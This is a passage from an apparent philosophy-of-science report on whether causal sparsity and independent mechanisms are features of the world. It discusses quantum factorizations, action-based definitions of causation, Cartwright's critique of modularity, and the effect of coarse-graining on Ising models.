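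Weinberger and colleagues also have an argument that does not start from any particular force or organism. They ask what the world must be like for causal inference to work, and they call the features it relies on the "worldly infrastructure" of causation. One can set out the argument in four premises:

1. Methods of causal inference, such as randomized trials, reliably lead to correct conclusions.
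2. They could not do this unless many variables and mechanisms in the world were independent of one another.
3. Researchers can often observe this independence directly.
4. Nobody has proposed a serious rival explanation for the success.

The conclusion is that the independence is a fact about the world.

Randomized trials support the claim of success well. People still agree that aspirin relieves headaches, though they have changed their minds about how it does so. Methods that rely on the independent mechanisms principle have a weaker record. Weinberger and colleagues write that these methods perform "well above chance" and cite the cause-effect pairs of Mooij and colleagues, but the additive-noise results on those pairs were not statistically significant.

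Randomization also shows why success requires independence. A trial can use coin tosses to assign patients to a drug or a placebo only if the tosses are independent of how ill the patients are. If a hidden common cause matched every toss to the patient's health, trials would give wrong answers and nobody could tell. We also observe independence directly in successive coin tosses, which are independent of one another and of stock prices, and in genes for different traits, which usually pass to offspring independently, except when they are linked.

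The fourth premise is meant to distinguish the argument from the familiar one that successful scientific theories must be roughly true. Physicists once made good predictions with theories in which light travelled through a mechanical ether, but there is no ether. A claim about what happens under an intervention commits its author to much less than such a theory does, so later theories rarely overturn it.

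But a rival explanation may be that modelers keep the variables that work. An economist whose variables give unstable results will redefine them or turn to another problem. If most failures disappear in this way, the remaining models would look successful even in a world where most variables were too entangled to give stable results. Simon saw this danger in 1962, when he wrote that complex systems without a hierarchy may "to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding".

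This objection weakens any inference from the success of causal methods to how common independence is. Weinberger and colleagues can accept this. In *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, a short companion essay, Weinberger, Williams and Woodward say that how far a given system has the features they list is an empirical question, to be settled case by case. They suggest that a system in general relativity may lack these features, because one cannot fully specify the matter in a region without the geometry of spacetime there. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to change the matter alone and observe the effect on the geometry.

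But selection does not fully explain this success. A modeler cannot always find variables that stay separate in several environments, as the example of the non-commuting stiffness matrices showed. So if she fixes her variables first and they keep giving correct predictions under new interventions, her choice alone cannot be the reason. In a drug trial, for example, researchers register the dose and the outcome before they treat anyone.

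The four premises do not establish that changes between environments are sparse, even if all of them are true. Weinberger and colleagues use "modularity" to mean that some causal relations can change while others stay the same. Neither modularity in this sense nor the independent mechanisms principle specifies how many change.

Weinberger and colleagues also concede, in favor of the descriptive position, that whether variables are independent can depend on their "grain", meaning how finely they describe things, and on the "cut" between the system and its environment. At some unattainable level of precision, the positions of the atoms in a coffee cup are correlated with the position of the person at the desk, because of gravity. The correlation disappears if one records atomic positions only to about the tenth digit. Similarly, rainfall counts as independent of crop growth over five years,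 although farming may affect the climate over a much longer period. They grant that choosing the grain and the cut well can sometimes leave few variables correlated and many independent.

They reply that approximate independence at one scale is still a feature of the world, because no choice of grain would separate the dependent variables from the independent ones if every variable influenced every other equally at every scale. With the four blocks, when the coupling between the pairs is 0.01, the averages of the pairs change slowly enough to serve as variables of their own. When the coupling is 1, every difference between blocks dies out at the same rate, so no grouping separates slow variables from fast ones.

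The reply seems right that the modeler does not create the gap in rates. But she still chooses the scale, and different scales call for different graphs. She should draw two separate pairs if she watches the blocks until time 2, and two averages that act on each other if she watches until time 100.

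## Whether quantum theory fixes the division into parts

Physical locality limits which things influence one another directly, but it presupposes a division into separate things. Forces that weaken with distance act between particles, and the heat in the last example flowed between four blocks that we had already treated as separate. In quantum theory, a physicist can write a complete law of motion without mentioning any parts. If such a law determined the parts, a realist would no longer have to assume that the physicist's variables are the right ones.

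The state of a quantum system is a vector of length 1 in a Hilbert space. For a finite system, this vector is a list of complex numbers. The smallest such system is a qubit, which has two distinguishable states, 0 and 1. Its list has two numbers, and their squared magnitudes are the probabilities of finding 0 and 1. Two qubits need four numbers, one each for 00, 01, 10 and 11. The Hamiltonian is now a matrix that determines how the state changes over time. Its eigenvalues are the possible energies, and the list of these energies is called the spectrum.

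A list of four numbers describes two qubits only if we also specify a tensor product structure, or factorization, which is a rule for reading the large space as a combination of smaller ones. Suppose the four energies are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table gives two ways to label the states with these energies.

| Energy | First factorization | Second factorization |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 01 | 01 |
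| 2 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 10 |

The Hamiltonian is the same in both factorizations. In the first, the energy is twice the first qubit's value plus the second qubit's value, so the qubits do not interact. In the second, changing the second qubit from 0 to 1 raises the energy by 1 if the first qubit is 0 and lowers it by 1 if the first qubit is 1, so the qubits interact.

One can also rotate the whole space before labelling it. The rotations that quantum theory allows in four dimensions have 16 continuous parameters, and only 7 of these preserve a given factorization, by rotating each qubit separately or changing the overall phase. The other nine parameters describe different ways to divide the same space into two qubits. In *Quantum Mereology*, Carroll and Singh (2020) ask which division is right (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They complain that physicists nearly always assume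 the answer, since someone who starts with two particles already knows how to divide the space.

### Hamiltonians with local parts

In *Locality from the Spectrum*, Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017) look for factorizations in which the Hamiltonian is local. They call a Hamiltonian $k$-local if each of its terms involves at most $k$ parts. Being $k$-local is a weaker condition than having a sparse graph, because a 2-local Hamiltonian may still contain a term for every pair of parts. Their theorems also cover stricter conditions, such as a chain in which only neighbours interact.

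Changing the factorization does not change the energies. A Hamiltonian is therefore local in some factorization only if a local Hamiltonian with the same spectrum exists. If two qubits do not interact, each energy of the pair is a sum of one number from each qubit, so the lowest and highest energies must have the same sum as the middle two. The energies 0, 1, 2 and 3 satisfy this condition, but 0, 1, 2 and 4 do not, so no factorization removes the interaction from a system with the second set of energies.

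Larger systems fail for a similar reason. Ten qubits have 1,024 energies, but a 2-local Hamiltonian for them has only 436 adjustable coefficients. 2-local Hamiltonians can therefore produce only a measure-zero subset of all spectra, so a Hamiltonian drawn at random has probability zero of being exactly 2-local in any factorization. This supports the realist more than any result for classical variables, where a description without interactions exists near almost any state of any smooth system.

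The surplus of energies over coefficients also suggests that the spectrum might determine a local Hamiltonian completely. (The metal blocks had no such surplus, with four rates and six couplings.) Counting does not prove this. Cotler and colleagues prove only that if one suitable example in a class of local Hamiltonians on a system of fixed size has only one local factorization, then so do almost all the others in the class. The exceptions are, roughly, the solutions of polynomial equations, and a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is nonzero almost everywhere. Cotler and colleagues then looked for examples by computer.

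| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Almost no Hamiltonian of ten qubits is exactly 2-local in any factorization | Proof |
| Almost every 2-local Hamiltonian of ten qubits is 2-local in only finitely many factorizations | Proof, plus a numerical calculation on a random example |
| Almost every uniform chain of six qubits with neighbour interactions has only one factorization of that kind | Proof, plus 1,000 computer searches that found no second one |
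| The same holds for local systems of any finite size | Conjecture |

In all of these claims, two factorizations count as the same if the Hamiltonian has the same form in both, up to relabelling within or among the parts and one further trivial operation. None of the claims covers infinite-dimensional systems, so they do not apply directly to quantum fields.

The Ising chain is a well-known exception. Each spin in it interacts with its neighbours and with an external field. One can define new spins so that whether two neighbouring old spins agree is a property of a single new spin. The coupling and the field then exchange roles, apart from some terms at the ends, and the result is again a chain in which neighbours interact. But another property of each new spin depends on all the old spins up to that point in the chain. The two descriptions are equally sparse but divide the chain into different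 parts, as a defender of the descriptive position would expect. If Cotler and colleagues are right, such cases are rare among local Hamiltonians, though physicists have found several important enough to study.

### Two meanings of "unique"

In *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?*, Stoica (2024) proves that no method based on the spectrum alone can give a unique factorization. In the two-qubit example, for instance, a third factorization could match the first except that it assigns the label 11 to minus the vector with energy 3. The energies and their labels would be unchanged, so the spectrum cannot be used to choose between the two factorizations.

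The first and third factorizations still differ on whether the state is entangled. Two qubits are entangled if the state of the pair cannot be described by giving a separate state for each qubit. A list $(a,b,c,d)$ describes unentangled qubits exactly when $ad=bc$. In the first factorization, the vector has the list $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so the qubits are unentangled. In the third, the same vector has the list $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$, which gives $ad=-\tfrac14$ and $bc=\tfrac14$, so the qubits are maximally entangled.

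Any other phase could replace $-1$. Each of the four energy states can take its own phase without affecting the Hamiltonian. Only three independent combinations of these phases preserve the factorization, which leaves one free parameter that changes it. The number of such parameters grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and by Stoica's bounds it is at least 1,013 for ten qubits.

Stoica adds a physical argument. Time evolution leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, so if the Hamiltonian determined a single factorization, time evolution would have to preserve it. Parts that started out unentangled would then never become entangled, but in real systems they do.

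This theorem does not contradict Cotler and colleagues, who count the first and third factorizations as equivalent because the Hamiltonian has the same form in both. They use "unique" to describe the local form of the Hamiltonian, whereas Stoica uses it to describe the parts themselves. He argues that their weaker sense is useless for describing the world because it treats states with different entanglement as physically the same.

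The weaker sense still matters for sparsity, because all equivalent factorizations have the same number of parts and the same graph of interactions. A realist might therefore be able to use the spectrum to establish that a system is a chain of ten qubits. But the spectrum would not establish which physical quantity is the value of the third qubit, and anyone who wanted to intervene on that qubit would need to know this.

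### Parts that are nearly separate

Cotler and colleagues prove that exact locality is rare but leave open how common approximate locality is. Approximate locality is common, at least for the random matrices that physicists use to model chaotic systems. Loizeau and Sels (2024), in *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, report an earlier finding that 2-local Hamiltonians can reproduce the spectra of such matrices with an error that shrinks exponentially as the system grows. One likely reason is that large random matrices have nearly the same distribution of energies, so an approximation that works for one will nearly work for the rest.

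In the 2024 paper, Loizeau and Sels divide random Hamiltonians into two halves. If the halves did not interact, every energy of the whole would be a sum $A_n+B_m$ of an energy from each half. The method searches for two short lists of energies whose pairwise sums come closest to the given spectrum. The largest error again fell exponentially with the number of qubits. With ten qubits, entanglement between the halves grew about 100 times more slowly than in an arbitrary division. But the gaps between neighbouring energies also shrink exponentially, so a small error in the energies does not guarantee that the halves stay separate for long. Loizeau and Sels also leave open whether the best division is unique, apart from changes within each half.

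The energy spectrum contains some information about the number of parts. For $M$ independent qubits that contribute equally, the average fourth power of the energy, measured from the mean in units of the standard deviation, is $3-2/M$. This is 2.8 for 10 qubits and 2.998 for 1,000. A Gaussian distribution gives 3, and an exactly Gaussian spectrum gives no reason to prefer one division over another. Systems with only short-range interactions approach the Gaussian in a similar way, so in a large system the evidence about its parts is in very small deviations from the Gaussian.

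Cao, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) go further in *Wave packets from the spectrum*, showing that any Hamiltonian can be made to look like a theory of particles moving along a line. Their method repeatedly splits off a qubit that interacts as little as possible with the rest. It treats the resulting qubits as modes of vibration, like the normal modes of the two masses, and combines the modes into positions on a ring. Starting from a random Hamiltonian for 11 qubits, they obtained wave packets that mostly kept together and travelled at predictable speeds.

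This weakens the argument from rarity. The ring comes from the method, which assigns the modes to a one-dimensional pattern whatever the Hamiltonian and guarantees that the number of particles stays constant. Such a description exists for every system, like the straightened variables of the flow-box theorem. The result also covers only one particle at a time, since Cao and colleagues did not examine how several particles would interact. A realist can reply that locality in the actual world includes those interactions and holds in three dimensions, and that the construction reproduces neither feature.

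### Classical behaviour and the state

At every step of Cao and colleagues' method, many different qubits could be split off. Some of them overlap, and two that overlap can't both be split off. Weak interaction alone therefore doesn't determine the division into parts.

Carroll and Singh instead propose choosing the division that gives quasi-classical behaviour. They divide the space into a system and an environment of fixed sizes. The system must have states that remain nearly unentangled with the environment (robustness), and a quantity such as position must stay concentrated around a classical path (predictability). For each candidate division, they calculate how fast entanglement and the spread in position grow from a suitable starting state, express both as entropies, and choose the division in which the larger of the two is smallest. For most Hamiltonians, no division meets both requirements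 well.

Where such divisions exist, there may be several. Cao and colleagues describe work by Adil and colleagues, who searched random Hamiltonians for divisions with robust states and often found a variety of them for a single Hamiltonian. The Hamiltonian could look very different in each division, and Adil and colleagues call these divisions "realms".

Using the state as well as the Hamiltonian might narrow the choice, and Cao and colleagues argue for doing so. Several proposals in quantum gravity infer distances between parts from how entangled they are, and entanglement depends on the state. Loizeau and Sels had left the state out because they assumed that typical states lie close to the lowest-energy state. In the two-qubit example, requiring the vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ to be unentangled means choosing the first factorization over the third. But the vector $(1,0,0,0)$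 is unentangled in both, so the same requirement on it wouldn't decide between them.

Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio claimed in 2025 to have constructed a unique factorization from the Hamiltonian and the state together. Stoica's reply, *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"* (2026), argues that no such construction can describe change. Time evolution turns today's state into tomorrow's and leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged, so any rule that uses only the Hamiltonian and the state must transform the factorization in the same way as the state. If the parts it picks out today are unentangled, the parts it picks out tomorrow will be different but also unentangled. One could apply the rule once and keep the resulting factorization, but one would have to choose the moment at which to apply it. Carroll and Singh mention that entanglement was low in the early universe,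 which might single out a moment, though the construction would then depend on a fact about history as well as on the Hamiltonian and the state.

The realist would have a strong case if local Hamiltonians were rare and their parts unique, because sparsity would then be a fact about the spectrum that could easily have been otherwise. The evidence only partly supports these two conditions. Exact locality is rare and its form is probably unique in most small systems, but approximate locality is common, and physicists can only confirm locality approximately. The parts themselves are not unique in Stoica's sense.

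Carroll and Singh's criterion fits the relational position better. They prefer the classical division because they want the most "useful" one, and robust, predictable quantities are useful to someone who keeps records and makes forecasts. They also call the division into system and environment "a human convenience", which fits the descriptive position. A realist could still accept the result of the calculation as an objective fact about the Hamiltonian, since the calculation involves no observers.

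In practice, physicists find the parts by experiment. Cotler and colleagues note that one can define a factorization by sets of measurable quantities instead of labels, one set for each part, such that measuring a quantity in one set does not disturb those in another. Stoica likewise holds that the Hamiltonian and the state must be supplemented with observables and their physical meaning. If measurable quantities define the parts, two experimenters who could measure different sets of quantities on the same four-dimensional system could each be right about which two qubits it contains.

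## Defining mechanisms by the actions available

If the quantities experimenters can measure help define a system's parts, the actions they can take might define its mechanisms. Usually, though, a causal graph comes first and determines which actions count as interventions. Woodward's definition of an ideal intervention follows this order. As Dong sets it out, an intervention on $X$ meant to reveal its effect on $Y$ must override all other causes of $X$, affect $Y$ only through $X$, and be independent of anything that causes $Y$ by another route. Checking these conditions requires already knowing a good deal about what causes what.

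Janzing and Garrido Mejia illustrate this circularity with a box that has several knobs and an equal number of displays, each showing a voltage. Suppose that turning the first knob changes three displays. Whether the knob acts directly on only the first voltage depends on whether that voltage affects the other two, which is what we wanted to learn by turning the knobs. One could open the box and follow the wires, but tracing a wire from a knob to a voltage is no easier than tracing one between two voltages, and a variable such as gross national product has no wires to trace.

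One response is to accept the circularity. In a reply to critics, Woodward holds that causal conclusions follow from probabilities together with other causal knowledge, and he cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan, "no causes in, no causes out". If a researcher knows that a coin toss affects patients only through the pill it assigns, she can use the toss to learn what the pill does. But this response doesn't explain what makes her initial causal knowledge true.

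Another response starts from action. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) defends a theory that he and Peter Menzies published in 1993. The theory holds that people get the idea of a cause from their own experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. They can do this without a definition of "bringing about", just as they can learn the word "red" from samples without a definition. Janzing and Garrido Mejia also start from actions, but they want to define the causal structure of a particular system.

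### Elementary actions

The modeler first lists the elementary actions on the system. With two variables, $X$ causes $Y$ if every action on the list either changes $P(X)$ and preserves $P(Y\mid X)$, or changes $P(Y\mid X)$ and preserves $P(X)$. With more variables, a causal graph is valid if each elementary action changes at most one mechanism. In a second version of the definition, for single cases instead of distributions, an action either changes $X$ and preserves the rule linking $Y$ to $X$, or leaves $X$ unchanged.

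By definition, each elementary action changes one mechanism. But a given system may still have no causal structure, because there may be no graph that fits its list of actions. The definition also doesn't guarantee that shifts between environments are sparse, since a war may involve thousands of elementary actions.

The ball track from the start of the report shows why some actions seem more elementary than others. Suppose the child starts the ball either high or low on the slope, and the sensor registers it as fast or slow. We can reuse the probabilities from the first environment of the two-variable example. Someone now wants to raise the share of fast balls from 0.55 to 0.76 without changing how starting position depends on speed, so 82% of fast balls and 11% of slow ones must still have started high. That requires the following changes:

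| Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a high start | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Probability of a fast ball after a high start | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Probability of a fast ball after a low start | 0.20 | 0.39 |

An older child could make high starts more common, and moving the sensor could raise the other two probabilities. But the child would have to start high 65% of the time, and the sensor's new position would have to raise those two probabilities to 0.96 and 0.39. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think easy actions, like replacing the child, are unlikely to match these numbers so closely.

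### Red and blue balls

An urn holds ten red and ten blue balls, with more of each in a reserve beside it. Janzing and Garrido Mejia allow four actions: replacing a red ball with a blue one, replacing a blue ball with a red one, adding a red ball, and removing a red ball. A replacement changes both counts, but the number of red balls is still 20 minus the number of blue balls. Adding a red ball doesn't change the blue count, but it changes the rule to 21 minus the number of blue balls. These are the two kinds of action in the definition, so the number of blue balls causes the number of red balls. Adding a blue ball without changing the red count takes two actions, adding a red ball and then replacing a red ball with a blue one.

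If one can instead add or remove blue balls but not red ones, these actions don't change the red count, but they change how the blue count depends on it. By the same definition, red now causes blue. The variables and the replacements are the same in both cases, but the replacements count as interventions on blue in the first case and on red in the second. Janzing and Garrido Mejia grant that this dependence on the other actions "may be worrisome", but see no way to avoid it when the inner workings of a system don't determine the causal direction.

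One can extend the example to other lists of actions:

| Actions allowed | Causal structure |
|---|---|
| Replacements, adding and removing red | Blue causes red |
| Replacements, adding and removing blue | Red causes blue |
| Adding and removing red, adding and removing blue | No arrow |
| All of these | No graph of the two counts fits |

The last row fails because there are three independent kinds of change and only two mechanisms to assign them to, which is also why the three springs failed with two variables.

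The first two rows are evidence for the relational position, since the causal structure changes with the actions while the variables stay fixed. An arrow can also leave a trace in the data, which counts against a possible objection from the descriptive position that the arrows are mere labels. Suppose that separate coin tosses decide, in each round, whether to carry out each of the original four actions. The red count then equals a constant minus the blue count, plus a random term independent of the blue count. LiNGAM, an algorithm that infers arrows from linear relations with non-Gaussian noise, would find from the counts alone that blue causes red. It would find this arrow only because the coin tosses that control the two kinds of action are independent.

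With more colours, the actions also determine how sparse the graph is. In one version of the urn, there are four colours, numbered 1 to 4, and one can exchange a ball for one of a neighbouring colour, or add or remove a ball of colour 1. No action changes more than two counts, but the graph has an arrow between every pair of counts, six in all. For example, only exchanges between colours 2 and 3 change the combined count of colours 3 and 4. Without these exchanges, the count of colour 3 is a constant minus the count of colour 4. In the same way, each count depends on the counts of all higher-numbered colours.

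In another version, balls enter and leave only in packages. The smallest package contains one ball of colour 1, the next adds a ball of colour 2, and the largest contains all four colours. A single action can change all four counts, but the graph is a chain with three arrows, from 4 to 3 to 2 to 1. The number of variables an action affects therefore does not determine how dense the graph is, so Goyal and Bengio's observation that an action directly affects only a few variables is no argument for sparse interactions.

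In the urn with exchanges, all six arrows reverse if one adds and removes balls of colour 4 instead of colour 1. Janzing and Garrido Mejia admit that this conflicts with the idea that each mechanism is an independent part of nature. Exchanging a ball of colour 3 for one of colour 4 leaves colours 1 and 2 unchanged, although arrows lead to both, because the effects along different arrows cancel exactly. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cancellations because they would be coincidences, but here the list of actions guarantees them.

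Causal direction can depend as much on the system's state as on the available actions. In another of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, a rabbit keeper can change the number of rabbits, put out more or less food, or give the rabbits an appetizer. The variables are total daily consumption and daily consumption per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits changes only the total, while the appetizer changes both variables, so consumption per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits changes only consumption per rabbit, while putting out more food changes both, so the total causes consumption per rabbit. Since the keeper has the same options in both cases, a realist can point to the food supply as the fact about the world that decides the direction.

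### The dispute over modularity

Philosophers had argued for years about whether one can always change mechanisms one at a time. In *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, Hausman and Woodward (1999) defended the causal Markov condition, the independence condition that the graph of the star and its two orbiting bodies satisfied. They relied on modularity to argue that this condition is implicit in the view that people can use causes to manipulate their effects, and that nobody can give up one without the other.

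In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) replied that modularity can fail and generally does. The version she attacks requires every effect in a system to have a cause of its own, which affects nothing else in the system and can vary independently of the other such causes. Her main counterexample is a toaster in which a lever pushes up the rack when the toast is done. Because the rack is bolted to the lever, it must move exactly as the lever does, so no separate cause can move only the rack.

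Hausman answers that the lever is never the complete cause. The rack's movement also depends on the bolt, which has nothing to do with breaking the circuit, so the bolt could be the separate cause. Cartwright replies that the bolt is part of what defines the system, and removing it makes a different device. In her view, the law applies only to toasters of this design, not to levers and racks in general. Hausman could also point to disturbances that affect the rack and not the circuit. But Cartwright notes that disturbances often destroy the relation between cause and effect, whereas modularity requires something that can move the effect through its whole range of values.

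She also thinks modularity would rule out things that seem possible, such as a bomb that nobody can defuse. If a sealed device works only in a vacuum, and breaking the seal would affect every step inside, a defender of modularity must hold either that no one could build it or that its steps don't cause one another, and neither seems right.

Cartwright calls modular systems "epistemically convenient" because they make randomized experiments easier to interpret, and suspects that wishful thinking leads people to expect them everywhere. Medical trials show that researchers can manage without modularity. Giving patients a medicine also makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Researchers give the control group a similar treatment without the drug, so that the psychological effects balance out, instead of looking for a way to deliver the drug without those effects.

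The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that without modularity, it is ambiguous what would have happened if one variable had been different. Cartwright answers that any rule that always gives a definite answer would remove the ambiguity, whether or not it assumes modularity.

Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and rebuilt it. *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward, 2004) added that violations of the causal Markov condition conflict with the common expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, answered that their proof is invalid, and that its premise concerns which relations pass a certain test for causation, not whether people can use causes to manipulate effects. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward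 on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds the argument invalid and its conclusion weaker than the condition. According to that paper, reformulating modularity would repair the argument but would probably add little insight.

The toaster shows that causation does not require modularity in Cartwright's sense, but we can't tell from a toaster and some imagined devices how often modularity fails. The toaster is also a problem for Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition, because if someone can only press the lever, all her actions move the lever and rack together, and the definition allows a causal arrow in either direction. Cartwright would say that the lever moves the rack regardless, and she mentions tests of causation that don't depend on separate manipulation, such as whether one thing transfers energy to the other. Actions can determine the direction only if someone can move the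 rack without moving the lever, as a repairer with a spanner can.

### Choosing variables that people can act on

Janzing and Garrido Mejia mostly take the variables as given. Woodward has proposed criteria for choosing them, and Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists seven. Three concern actions directly: it should be clear what would happen if someone changed the variable, changing it should have unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest, and it should be possible to change it independently of them. The other four favour variables that satisfy the causal Markov condition, allow nearly deterministic relations, keep the same relations when background conditions change, and produce a graph that accurately represents the causal dependencies.

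The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else in a day can't be changed independently, because they always add up to 24. Nobody can add an hour of work without taking it from something else, so no experiment could isolate the effect of the extra hour.

None of the seven criteria specifies how many arrows the graph should have, so if variables that satisfied them usually had sparse graphs, a realist could count that as evidence that sparsity belongs to the world. The same reasoning fails for independent mechanisms, because a modeler who keeps only variables that people can change separately has already selected for something close to independence.

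The criteria can also be hard to apply, as Greene (2020) argues for the social sciences in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*. Dong gives the example of race. People disagree about whether race is biological, social or both, so they also disagree about what an ideal intervention on race would change. Rice objects that the available data, measurements and mathematical techniques limit scientists' choice of variables before any of Woodward's criteria apply.

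The statistician Paul Holland proposed the stricter rule that only things an experimenter could in principle assign as a treatment can be causes. Dong finds this too restrictive because it excludes attributes such as mass, whose effects are well-defined. He allows interventions that are merely conceivable. For instance, Newtonian mechanics determines how doubling the moon's distance from the earth would by itself change the tides, even if no physical process could double that distance without affecting the tides in some other way.

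### Whether the modeler comes back in

Janzing and Garrido Mejia leave it to others to explain why some actions are more elementary than others, which gives the modeler considerable freedom. In the example of the two masses, a modeler who treats taps on single masses as elementary will describe the system by the two positions, while one who treats jolts of the table and matched opposite pushes as elementary will use their sum and difference.

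The framework restricts this freedom somewhat. Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that an action that changes only one mechanism in a large graph still changes at most one after the modeler drops some variables, as long as no dropped variable is a common cause of two that remain. So leaving out such variables cannot make an elementary action look complex. But the theorem takes the large graph as given, and it holds for both descriptions of the masses.

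Physics might provide an independent standard for which operations count as elementary. In quantum computing, as Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out, an operation is elementary because known physical interactions carry it out, and researchers have used such standards to measure how complex it is to cool a system of molecules. For large problems, the choice of elementary operations doesn't affect how the number of steps grows. For a single finite task it can matter a lot, just as the choice of universal machine can for short descriptions.

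What a particular agent can do is a physical fact. A person can raise the pressure of a gas with a piston but cannot set the velocity of each molecule, and physics explains why. Price and Menzies compare causation to colour, which on one account is a tendency to look a certain way to normal observers. An unseen tomato is still red on this account. Likewise, causal structure could depend on what agents can do and still be a fact, though agents with finer tools might find a different structure in the same gas.

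It is hard to decide which actions should count. If only feasible actions count, the moon's distance is not a causal variable, although its effect on the tides seems as real as any other. But if every conceivable action counts, the urn has no causal structure, because we can imagine adding balls of either colour as well as exchanging them. A defender of the relational position could avoid both problems by counting the changes that actually happen to a system, whatever causes them. Identical systems in different surroundings could then have different causal variables, just as the best variables for the two masses depended on which springs wore out.

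## What coarse-graining does to sparse interactions

Coarse-graining replaces many detailed variables with fewer summary variables, and it can either preserve sparsity or destroy it. Most variables that people measure or act on are summaries of this kind. The pressure on a piston, for example, summarizes the motion of a vast number of molecules. Physical locality applies first to the molecules. Even if each molecule interacts directly with only a few others, each summary variable may interact directly with many others.

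### Dropping one variable

The simplest way to coarse-grain is to drop some variables and keep the others as they are. If the variables have a joint Gaussian distribution, their direct dependences appear in the precision matrix $\Lambda$, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The entry $\Lambda_{ij}$ is zero exactly when variables $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the others, so we can draw a link between two variables wherever the entry is not zero. Dropping a set $B$ of variables and keeping a set $A$ gives the kept variables a new precision matrix, called a Schur complement:

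$$\Lambda'=\Lambda_{AA}-\Lambda_{AB}\,\Lambda_{BB}^{-1}\,\Lambda_{BA}$$

Dropping a single variable $h$ gives $\Lambda'_{ij}=\Lambda_{ij}-\Lambda_{ih}\Lambda_{hj}/\Lambda_{hh}$. The second term is nonzero whenever $i$ and $j$ were both linked to $h$, so dropping a variable links all its neighbours to one another, barring exact cancellations.

Suppose a hub has four neighbours that have no links among themselves. Let the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ be 1 and the entries for the four links $-0.4$. Marginalizing out the hub links every pair of neighbours, so the network now has six links instead of four. Their entries are $-0.16$, and the diagonal entries are 0.84. Each link is weaker than the original ones, with the correlation between two linked variables, given the others, falling from 0.4 to 0.19.

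Removing a hub with $n$ neighbours replaces its $n$ links with $n(n-1)/2$ links among those neighbours. Two links become one, three remain three, and ten become forty-five, so the number of links grows only when the hub has four or more neighbours. Dropping variables from the middle of a chain therefore never adds links, since each has only two neighbours. If the hub was a common cause of its neighbours, the new links are not causal arrows between them, because the hub has become a hidden confounder.

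### Removing every second spin

The Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, shows what happens when one drops many variables at once. Every site of a lattice carries a spin $s_i$, which is either $+1$ or $-1$, and only neighbouring sites interact:

$$P(s)\propto\exp\Big(K\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}s_is_j\Big)$$

The coupling $K$ is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. When $K$ is positive, neighbouring spins tend to agree, more strongly at low temperatures.

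Suppose the sites form a chain, and we sum the probability over both values of $s_2$, which sits between $s_1$ and $s_3$. The sum of $e^{Ks_2(s_1+s_3)}$ is $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct interaction $Ae^{K's_1s_3}$ also takes two values, so we can match them by setting $Ae^{K'}=2\cosh 2K$ and $Ae^{-K'}=2$. Dividing the first equation by the second, as *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026) does, gives

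$$K'=\tfrac12\ln\cosh 2K$$

Removing every second spin, a step physicists call decimation, leaves a chain in which only neighbours interact, with a weaker coupling. If the coupling $K$ starts at 1, it falls to 0.66 after one step, and then to 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. The chain stays sparse, and spins that are far apart are almost independent.

Now take a square lattice and remove the spins on the black squares of a checkerboard. Each removed spin has four neighbours, and summing over its values gives $2\cosh(K(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4))$. This has three possible values, depending on whether the four neighbours all agree, one differs from the rest, or they split two against two. A constant and a single strength for all pairs cannot match three values, so we need a term that involves all four spins. Let the logarithm be $a+b\sum_{i<j}s_is_j+c\,s_1s_2s_3s_4$. Then

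$$a+6b+c=\ln(2\cosh 4K),\qquad a-c=\ln(2\cosh 2K),\qquad a-2b+c=\ln 2$$

Subtracting the third equation from the first gives $b=\tfrac18\ln\cosh 4K$, and $c$ follows from the second.

The kept spins form a new square lattice, turned by 45 degrees, with a removed spin at the centre of every square. Two spins on the same side of a square belong to two squares, so they receive the coupling $b$ twice. Two spins on a diagonal receive it once. The new couplings, which *Towards quantifying information flows* (2021) lists, are $K'$ between nearest neighbours, $L'$ along diagonals and $M'$ among the four corners of a square:

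$$K'=\tfrac14\ln\cosh 4K,\qquad L'=\tfrac18\ln\cosh 4K,\qquad M'=\tfrac18\ln\cosh 4K-\tfrac12\ln\cosh 2K$$

| Original $K$ | Nearest neighbours, $K'$ | Diagonals, $L'$ | Four corners, $M'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.073 | 0.036 | −0.003 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.118 | −0.027 |
| 1.0 | 0.827 | 0.413 | −0.249 |

Each spin interacted directly with four others before the step and interacts with eight after it.

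Deleting the diagonal and four-spin couplings to keep the graph sparse removes the phase transition from the model. Without them, each step would replace $K$ with $\tfrac14\ln\cosh 4K$, which is smaller for every positive $K$. The interaction would keep weakening, and distant spins would be nearly independent at any temperature. But the physicist Lars Onsager's exact solution shows that the lattice has a phase transition at a critical coupling of about 0.441, above which most spins point the same way across the whole lattice.

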